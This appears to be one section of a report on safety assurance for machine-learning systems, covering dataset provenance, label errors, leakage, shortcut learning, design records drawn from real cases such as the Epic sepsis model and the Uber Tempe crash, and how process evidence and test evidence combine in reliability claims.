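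| Labellers | Twelve trained staff, two for each frame, with a written rule for hidden signs |
| Exclusions | 2,700 frames with German-only signs and 400 blurred frames |
| Transformations | Resizing; synthetic rain on 2,000 frames, each linked to its original |
| Versions | Version 3, with the changes since version 2 and the models trained on each |

An assurer can find problems here that wouldn't show up in a test score. The filming dates rule out most winter conditions. Removing blurred frames made the dataset easier than real driving, where the car's camera will sometimes produce them. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a similar exclusion in a real study. Researchers predicting autism left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so their results probably looked better than they would have in practice.

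Provenance also matters for security. An attacker who tampers with a public dataset can insert examples that make the trained model misbehave whenever a certain pattern appears. Ashmore and colleagues knew of no general way to detect such a backdoor, so they recommended using trustworthy sources and protecting data against changes in transit. Buyers of ready-made models often receive no record of the training data.

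In 2018 Gebru and colleagues introduced datasheets, which describe datasets in a standard format. This makes it easier to compare datasets and notice what is missing, but the dataset's maker writes the datasheet, so somebody has to check it. SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) lists 24 properties of data, including traceability (a link back to the source), history (an audit trail of changes) and verifiability. It also requires teams to assess the safety impact of missing data and to renew their evidence whenever they reuse data for a new purpose. For example, German images that were adequate for a mapping product would need a new justification before being used in a British car.

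Medical guidance has moved in the same direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) calls for design processes that record decisions with their rationale and ensure that data are traceable and authentic. The International Electrotechnical Commission's data management specification, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC, 2026), applies to data suppliers as well as device manufacturers. This is useful because a manufacturer often cannot reconstruct facts that its supplier never recorded.

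The same word can have different meanings in these documents. SCSC defines completeness as having "nothing missing or lost". A dataset with every file intact but no pictures taken in rain could arguably meet that definition, yet it would fail DR5. An assurer therefore has to check which definition a supplier's certificate uses.

### Wrong labels

Even a carefully documented dataset can contain faults that nobody has noticed. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten public datasets commonly used to compare models. They trained models to predict each item's label and flagged items where the disagreement between the predicted and given labels suggested an error. Five paid workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was examined. A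 label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a large collection of sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or nearly 6%. That is more than the 5% of frames that SR1 allows the stop-sign detector to miss. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the items that the models did not flag.

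Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the existing tests. On the mislabelled items, however, larger models tended to agree with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and to do worse once the labels were corrected, because they had learned the labellers' habits. In ImageNet, a 6% increase in the prevalence of mislabelled images would have been enough for a small network to outperform a larger one on correct labels. The ordinary test would still have favoured the larger one, so a developer who trusted the uncorrected score would have chosen the worse model.

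Some labels have no obvious correction. Most workers agreed on the model's suggested alternative for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. In other cases they saw both objects, saw neither, or could not agree. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Labellers need a written rule for such cases, and it should be based on the hazard. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, suggest that at least three experts should check each image of a skin lesion and label it cancerous if in doubt. This would make a missed cancer less likely but cause more false alarms.

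The way experts settle disagreements can matter as much as their skill. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans by Krause and colleagues, in which three retinal specialists labelled the images first by majority vote and then by discussing their differences. The same model made 30% fewer errors when judged against the discussed labels than against the majority vote. A provenance record should therefore include how the labellers settled disagreements as well as their qualifications.

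Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) show in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* how to build such a check into a safety case. Their tool flags doubtful labels in a set of traffic-sign images with the same technique that Northcutt and colleagues used. A person reviews the flagged labels, and the tool stores the results with the versions of the data and the model so that an outside assessor can repeat the work. But if labellers consistently make the same mistake, the model may learn it, and the technique may then miss the wrong labels. Having independent experts relabel a random sample can catch some of these errors.

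### Leakage between training and test data

A model can also get a high score because the test gives away the answers. Leakage occurs when the way people collect, divide or process the data creates a link between the inputs and the right answer that will not exist in use. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart:

- having no separate test set
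- processing both sets together
- choosing the model's inputs with the help of the test data
- leaving duplicates in both sets

In another type, an input reveals the answer, as when a model that predicts high blood pressure receives a list of the patient's blood-pressure drugs. The remaining types concern test data that do not fit the claim because they are older than the training data, come from the same people as the training data, or are a biased sample.

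The stop-sign project could easily introduce leakage. Suppose the team adds synthetic rain to a photograph and then divides all the images at random. The dry original may go into the training set and the rainy copy into the test set, so the model is tested on a sign used in training. The same problem arises with successive video frames of one sign, or with several scans of one patient. The remedy is to divide the data by sign or by patient before making altered copies. This is why the invented provenance record links each rainy frame to its original.

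Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields and found errors affecting 329 papers, with leakage in every field. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), gives 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts do not measure how common leakage is, because they depend on which fields researchers have reviewed. They also cover research papers rather than safety-critical products, whose developers may have stricter controls.

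Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction in detail. Several papers in that field had reported that complex machine-learning models performed much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those papers contained leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and in another, the inputs included close substitutes for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

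Kapoor and Narayanan report that nobody could have caught these leakage errors by reading the papers. Even a prominent paper can contain unnoticed leakage. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* gathered more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage. An assurer who receives only a developer's test report is in the same position as those papers' readers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a sheet explaining why each type of leakage is absent. A safety case could include a similar sheet, with the generation log and the code that divided the data as evidence.

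### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model can learn to rely on the wrong features even when its dataset has correct labels and properly separated test data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who found that models trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital did not work as well on X-rays from another, because hospitals produce their images in subtly different ways. Such a model may use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the disease.

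A model can score well by relying on a shortcut, as an invented example shows. Hospital A treats serious chest disease and supplies 1,000 X-rays, 400 of which show pneumonia. Hospital B supplies 1,000 routine X-rays, 20 of which show pneumonia. A model that ignores the lungs and reports pneumonia whenever it detects Hospital A's printed marker finds 400 of the 420 cases, or 95%. Its 600 false alarms would reveal the shortcut, but a real network can combine the marker with some genuine signs of disease, which would reduce the false alarms and make the shortcut harder to notice. Splitting the images at random into training and test sets does not expose the problem, because the marker predicts pneumonia equally well in both sets, even though it would not predict pneumonia at a third hospital.

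The four data properties cover this fault. Ashmore and colleagues count a dataset as incomplete if it links features that are unrelated in the world, such as an animal and the background behind it. However, a table of conditions will reveal the link only if somebody has thought to include the hospital. The team can then compare the share of positive cases across hospitals, scanners and dates. In the invented example, 40% against 2% would be an obvious warning. A stronger check is to verify the model on images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

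Fixing one fault in a dataset can create another. If the team adds synthetic rain only to the stop signs, the artificial streaks become a clue that a stop sign is present. The model could then score well on synthetic rain by detecting the streaks instead of the sign, and the new images would have met DR5 while making the dataset worse.

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 has done more to help teams manage these risks than to help them detect them. It gives teams properties to check, records to keep and, in medicine, duties that extend to suppliers. Paterson and colleagues still list how to justify the desired data properties from a safety perspective as an open question. Adelard calls for research into how its data principles (relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness) should apply to training and test data. An assurer can reject a dataset for a specific fault, such as having no real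 images of heavy rain, but no accepted method yet shows how many such images would be enough.

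## Which design and implementation choices must be recorded?

A model's behaviour depends on design choices as well as data. Two teams could train on the same road images and end up with detectors that fail in different situations, because each team also chooses what the model predicts, how to train it and what the car does with its output. A bad choice may not be a coding error, so a reviewer could check every line of the program and miss it. But people can usually explain these choices in plain language, even when nobody can interpret the model itself.

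| Choice | A hazard it can create | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | The model predicts something easy to measure that differs from what matters | Definition of the target, compared with the real aim |
| Inputs | An input arrives only after staff have noticed the problem | List of inputs, with the time each becomes available |
| Algorithm | The model cannot represent something the task needs | Alternatives considered, with reasons and known weaknesses |
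| Starting weights | The model inherits weaknesses from an earlier one | Source and version of the weights, and the data behind them |
| Loss | Training treats a missed pedestrian and a false alarm as equally bad | Formula, with the penalty for each kind of error |
| Training settings and random seed | An arbitrary setting changes behaviour in unfamiliar conditions | All settings and seeds tried, with each run's results |
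| Selection among candidates | The winner has the best average but does badly on a dangerous case | Results for every candidate, and the rule for choosing |
| Decision threshold | The system misses more cases than anyone intended | Threshold, the data used to set it, and both error rates |
| Conversion to the target hardware | Rounding the weights changes some outputs | Safety tests repeated on that hardware |
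| Use of the output | The system ignores a correct output or reacts too late | Rules and delays between output and action |

### What the model predicts

Many US health systems use software to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used product. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care they would need. It did not use race as an input. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software therefore underestimated their needs. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

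Testing the outputs against the training label would have found little wrong, because the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers exposed the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual health. The design record shows the cause, because anyone who reads that the training target was cost can ask, before the software scores any patients, whether cost and need differ for some of them. It also points to the remedy of training on a measure of health instead, since collecting more data with the same label would not have helped.

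### Which inputs it may use, and when they arrive

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5.

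Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis, the outcome the model predicts. Epic used billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls this definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

The inputs caused a less obvious problem because they included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score at 2.15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5. A test would count this as a correct warning nearly three hours ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

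*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.62 when counting scores issued before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when scores issued after clinicians had recognised sepsis were also left out. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic replied that other organisations with different workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients.

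Output testing exposed the poor performance only years after release, and the cause cannot be determined from an AUC of 0.63. The result also varies with the hospital and the method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of this version. With the list of inputs and the definition of the target, an assurer could have asked in 2018 whether each input could exist before a clinician suspected sepsis.

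Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes its new target, Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they measured against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. This check matters because the inputs still include medicines the patient has received. Epic had also changed the algorithm, and each site had tuned the model to its own patients, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the new target.

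Even a clinical definition can be a poor target for an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that warns one hour before the patient meets the definition has predicted its target correctly, but its warning comes about six hours after these clinicians would have started antibiotics.

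### From algorithm to finished model

The algorithm limits what a model can learn. For example, a network that examines one video frame at a time cannot tell whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still, and more training will not change that. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) therefore considers it essential for the safety argument to justify that the chosen technique can meet its requirements.

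Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so teams often start with the weights of an existing model. In Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example, the team reuses weights from an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are similar. But a truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's. An assurer who knows the weights came from a truck can ask for tests on signs seen from a car's height, but would not know to ask if the design record listed only a "pretrained network".

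The loss function determines which errors training penalizes most. Suppose two detectors process 1,000 frames, 50 of which show a pedestrian. Detector A misses 20 pedestrians and raises no false alarms, while detector B misses 5 and raises 30 false alarms. If every error counts as 1, A has the lower total, at 20 against 35. If a miss counts as 10, B has the lower total, at 80 against 200. Burton suggests that it may be better to reduce misses and tolerate occasional false alarms, since later processing can often filter these out. A filter can discard a detection that appears in only one frame, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector never reported. The right penalty therefore depends on the filter, and if another team later removes the filter, they will know to review the penalty only if the reason for it was recorded.

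Training settings include how much each step adjusts the weights and when training stops. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team that stopped training once the loss had barely changed for ten rounds. Stopping then helps prevent overfitting, but average loss can level off while a model still performs poorly on rare cases. The log should therefore record the stopping rule and the results for those cases.

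Teams usually train many candidate models and choose one. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that all reach the required accuracy for each of ten kinds of object, although each is better at a different kind, so the best choice for country roads may be wrong for a city.

Selection also tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose the team tests 100 candidates, each 95% accurate, on 1,000 images. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 96.7% by luck. The real effect is usually smaller, because similar models tested on the same images make many of the same mistakes. An assurer still needs to know how many candidates there were, and should rely on the winner's score on the verification data.

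### Equal scores, different behaviour

Underspecification is the most important technical reason to record small choices. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a development process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of the process, rather than the data or the score, then determine which of these models the team gets.

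Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number still susceptible and N the whole population. Each infected person passes on the disease at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average, so

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early on almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I.

The early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If it is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 with D equal to 10 days, or 0.7 with D equal to 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the full equations predict that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

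Neural networks have far more parameters that the data can leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks with the same data, code and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices, such as the starting weights. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

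Most of the fall from 76% to 20% was common to all 50 networks, so the seed explains only the differences between them. Those differences still matter because a developer ships one network, and the usual test cannot show which networks are better.

The same thing happened with medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. They then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. Two networks that differed only in their seed reacted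 very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times from those that changed in the other.

Removing a shortcut that improves the test score may reduce accuracy, but when several models have equal scores, a team can add a requirement without necessarily losing accuracy. In a preliminary result, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs and its ordinary score stayed the same. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) develops this idea. A team can examine a whole set of equally accurate models to find out, for instance, how much any of them must rely on a particular input.

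Later work has found the problem elsewhere. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared speech-recognition models trained with different seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy recordings like those used in training, but 18.6% on Common Voice, a different collection. The model that did best on the easy recordings did worst on Common Voice. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

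Recording the random seed helps someone repeat a training run, but the seed's value has no meaning in itself. The team should also record how many seeds it tried, how much the resulting models differed under changed conditions, and why it chose this one. If it tried only one seed, the assurer has no measure of that variation. Tests under changed conditions must use the exact model that will enter service, because results from a model trained with another seed may not apply to it, even if both have the same average score.

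### From score to action

A sepsis score triggers an alert only if it passes a threshold. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems in the 2026 study needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. The University of Michigan needed 14, so if it had copied Emory Healthcare's threshold of 37, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its cases. The record should therefore name the site whose data set the threshold. It should also state what share of alerts are false, because only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds developed sepsis.

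A rule about when to use the score can matter as much as the threshold. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so flagging 60% of the remaining cases means flagging 42% of all cases. An alert might have added little for people who were already so ill on arrival, but a hospital deciding how far to rely on the model needs to know the 42% figure.

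The finished model may also change when it is installed in the product. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the model that stores each weight with less precision. A score of 0.51 might then become 0.49 and fall below a threshold of 0.5. They therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

A correct output is useful only if the rest of the system responds properly. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) separate the safety requirements for understanding the surroundings from those for deciding what to do. When they analyse decisions, they look for actions that would be undesirable even if the system understood its surroundings perfectly.

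A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, involved failures of both kinds. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian. Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

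The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

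A test that counted detected objects would have scored this encounter as a success. A staged or simulated test with a person pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road could have exposed the failure, but only if somebody had thought to run it. The design record contains reasons to run such a test: the assumption about where people cross, the rule that discarded earlier positions, and the delay. An assurer could have questioned all three without examining the model's weights.

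### The model development log

AMLAS puts many of these records in a model development log. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) argue that the log is needed because developers commonly adjust a model by hand until it passes, and that this practice is unacceptable for safety-related systems. The log should state what changed in each round of training, which problem in the previous results prompted the change, and why the team expected it to help. The log also helps new team members avoid repeating failed experiments.

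Hawkins and colleagues use the log as evidence for three claims in the safety argument:

- Model type: the kind of model suits the safety requirements and other constraints, such as cost.
- Parameters: the team has tuned the model's parameters appropriately for those requirements.
- Process: the way the team developed the model, including its software tools and its decisions in each round, was appropriate.

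A separate claim, that the chosen model meets its requirements on the internal test data, rests on test results.

The quality of the recorded reasons matters more than the number of entries. In one sample entry from Hawkins and colleagues, the team explains that it set a threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a certain number. The entry gives a reason but omits how many real cases the model then missed. If the model detects stop signs, the number of signs it misses is what matters to a driver approaching the junction.

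The model development log also covers only some of the choices in the table. A team could choose a poor prediction target at AMLAS's requirements stage, before training begins, and a well-kept log would then show careful optimisation for that target. Assumptions about the hardware and the surrounding system go into a separate deployment log, and Uber's one-second delay was a decision about the vehicle as a whole. An assurer who asks only for the model development log could therefore miss the choices that mattered most in the health-cost and Tempe cases.

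## Does evidence about development show that the model is safe?

A team can keep careful data records and a full development log and still produce a bad model. These records document the team's work, but an assurer needs to know how the model will behave. Long before machine learning, engineers disagreed about how far evidence of the work supports claims about a product's behaviour. They distinguish process evidence, which concerns how a team built a product, from product evidence, which comes from examining or testing the product itself.

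### Why good records may prove little

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition networks whose development records would have been identical except for the random seed. An assurer who read only those records could not have told which networks performed better on pixelated photographs.

Process evidence has a firmer basis in conventional software than in machine learning. Adelard explains that each phase of conventional software development finds and removes faults from earlier phases. A record that a competent person reviewed the code is therefore a reason to trust it. A team that trains a network may follow every recommended practice, but it cannot review the weights in a similar way. Adelard thinks that removing faults phase by phase is unlikely to be possible for most trained models.

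Adelard also doubts that there is settled good practice to follow. Development is often experimental and varies with the algorithm and the data, so a standard written today could soon be out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, take the objection further for large generative models. A traditional safety case is an argument that a design is sufficient and that the system follows it. But developers of generative models discover many capabilities only after training, so the design documents can't have covered them.

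An older criticism is that a safety case can become mere paperwork. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

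The Nimrod case also shows a limit of product evidence. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That is a kind of test record, but it had not revealed a hazard that a careful study of the design could have found. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

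### Requiring both kinds of evidence

The UK's nuclear regulator asks for process and product evidence together. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, calls them two "legs" of one justification:

- Production excellence: the supplier shows that it followed current standards, managed quality and tested every function, from the first specification to the installed system.
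- Independent confidence building: people with no part in supplying the system examine the finished product, the way the supplier made it and the tests, preferably using different methods from the supplier's.

Strong evidence on one side can reduce what ONR expects on the other, but both must be sound. Each side also provides a check on the other. If the independent team finds many faults, ONR treats this as a reason to doubt the production process. The company responsible for the plant must then correct the known faults, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks. The same rule would suit datasets. If an outside expert relabels 1,000 images and finds 60 errors, the developer would need to correct those 60 and look for similar errors in the images that weren't sampled, because the same process labelled them.

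ONR gives a great deal of credit for this combination. Without a robust justification, the lowest failure rate it generally lets a developer claim for a computer-based system is about three in every ten demands (occasions when the system has to act). The best available justification lowers that limit to one in 10,000 for a single system.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was licensed in the early 1990s. The original target was one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted the lower claim based on the production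 process and extensive analysis of the code. Engineers ran a large programme of statistical tests only after licensing, and the results supported one in 1,000 with high confidence.

That software was open to inspection, and a trained model would have weaker support on both sides. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on deterministic methods, such as analysing the code, with statistical tests in support. Adelard says that independent checks of a trained model often amount to black-box testing. It concludes that a trained component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. An operator might still justify using one if it removes more risk than it adds.

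### How many tests is a good record worth?

Bayes' rule shows how development evidence and tests can combine. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that a model is either good and fails on one input in 10,000, or bad and fails on one in 100. It passes 300 independent tests that represent real use. A good model would do so with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.970, and a bad one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The rule multiplies the odds that the model is good by the ratio of these two numbers:

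odds after testing = odds before testing × 0.970/0.049 ≈ odds before testing × 19.8.

An assurer who knows nothing about the development might start at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The tests raise the odds to 19.8 to 1, a probability of about 0.952. A second assurer, who has studied the dataset and development log, starts at 0.9, or 9 to 1. The same tests raise those odds to 178 to 1, a probability of about 0.994.

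Each clean test multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, so the first assurer would need ln 9/ln 1.01 ≈ 221 more clean tests to catch up with the second. Development evidence is worth more when tests are worse at distinguishing the good model from the bad one. If the bad model failed on one input in 5,000, starting at a probability of 0.9 would be worth about 22,000 clean tests.

This result depends on whether the evidence justifies a probability of 0.9. If a closer reading of the log supports only 0.6, the log is worth 41 tests and the final probability is 0.967. If the log is an empty formality, it is worth nothing, and the second assurer will have reported a 0.6% chance that the model is bad when the tests alone left a 4.8% chance. To check the 0.9, somebody would need to know what fraction of earlier models with similar records turned out to be good. Few developers are likely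 to have such a history while their methods keep changing.

### Using only the beliefs the evidence supports

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of beliefs an assurer has to state. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assurer states only probabilities supported by good evidence, such as evidence of the quality of the development process. Many sets of beliefs are consistent with those probabilities, and the method finds the one that gives the worst result after the test results are taken into account.

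Before any tests, the worst result can be severe. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The expert has said nothing about the other 1%, and in the worst case the system then fails every time. If y is the claimed failure rate and x is the doubt about it, Bishop and colleagues show that the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as

x + y − xy.

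Here that is just over one in 100, a thousand times worse than the rate in which the expert was 99% confident.

Clean tests greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. Suppose an assurer is 90% confident that a model fails on at most one input in 10,000, and states no other belief. Before testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next input is about one in 10. After 300 clean tests, it falls to about one in 4,300 by Salako and Muhammad's formula. This worst case arises if the assurer's remaining 10% of belief before testing was on a failure rate of about one in 280. A model with that rate fails often enough to matter, but still has about a one in three chance of passing all 300 tests.

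An assurer who started with 50% confidence would get a worst case of about one in 970 from the same tests. Development evidence therefore affects the result even under pessimistic assumptions. However, the method doesn't check whether the 90% was reasonable.

Confidence from testing also depends on the tests being independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can matter significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test results may influence one another and the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as more tests pass. The paper advises gathering enough evidence before starting operational tests. For a trained model, much of that evidence would have to come from the data and the design.

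### When both kinds of evidence share a weakness

The 300 tests and the development records supported each other because the example assumed that nothing was wrong with the data behind them. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, examined what happens when assumptions may be false. In one of their examples, an argument has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. Even if the assumption is true, the evidence leaves a 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Treating the claim as false whenever the assumption is false gives a total doubt of

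0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19,

so one argument gives 81% confidence.

They then add a second argument with the same weaknesses. Let r be the probability that both assumptions are false. The doubt becomes

0.1 × (1 − r) + r.

If r is 0.01, confidence rises to 89.1%, and if r is 0.05, it rises to 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%, so the second argument has added nothing. (The calculation is cautious. It gives no extra credit when two valid arguments agree, so confidence can never exceed 90%.)

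Machine learning makes this overlap likely, because the development records and the tests often rely on one collection of data. Suppose, in the 300-test example, there is a 5% chance that the whole collection differs from real use in a way that makes the model unsafe. Tests drawn from the collection cannot reduce that 5%. The confidence that the model is good in use then changes as follows:

| Chance of a shared flaw in the data | Tests alone (start at 0.5) | Tests and development evidence (start at 0.9) |
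|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 94.5% |

If there is no shared flaw, the development evidence cuts the remaining doubt to about a ninth. If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw, it cuts the doubt by less than half, and the combined confidence is lower than the tests alone seemed to give. Confidence then cannot pass 95%, however many tests the team adds from the same collection.

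Evidence about where the data came from can raise this ceiling. If the records show that the supplier filmed in every season and in the right country, an assurer might reduce the 5% to 1%, which raises the combined figure from 94.5% to 98.4%. Supporting an assumption behind the tests in this way may be the most useful thing development evidence does for a trained model, because more testing cannot do it. A general record of good practice only raises the starting probability. In the earlier example, the supplier's unsupported word put a similar ceiling on the adjusted recall figure.

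Two arguments can also interact in ways that are hard to foresee. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a system supported by failure-free tests and a mathematical check that the program meets its specification. In one case, each kind of evidence alone left about 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%. In another, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%.

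The explanation is that a long run without failures may mean either that the system is good or that whoever, or whatever, judges the test results is missing failures. In the model, a faulty judge also makes it more likely that the specification is faulty, and so that the system is worse. Littlewood and Wright found these numbers by searching for surprising cases, and leave open whether real experts would ever hold such beliefs.

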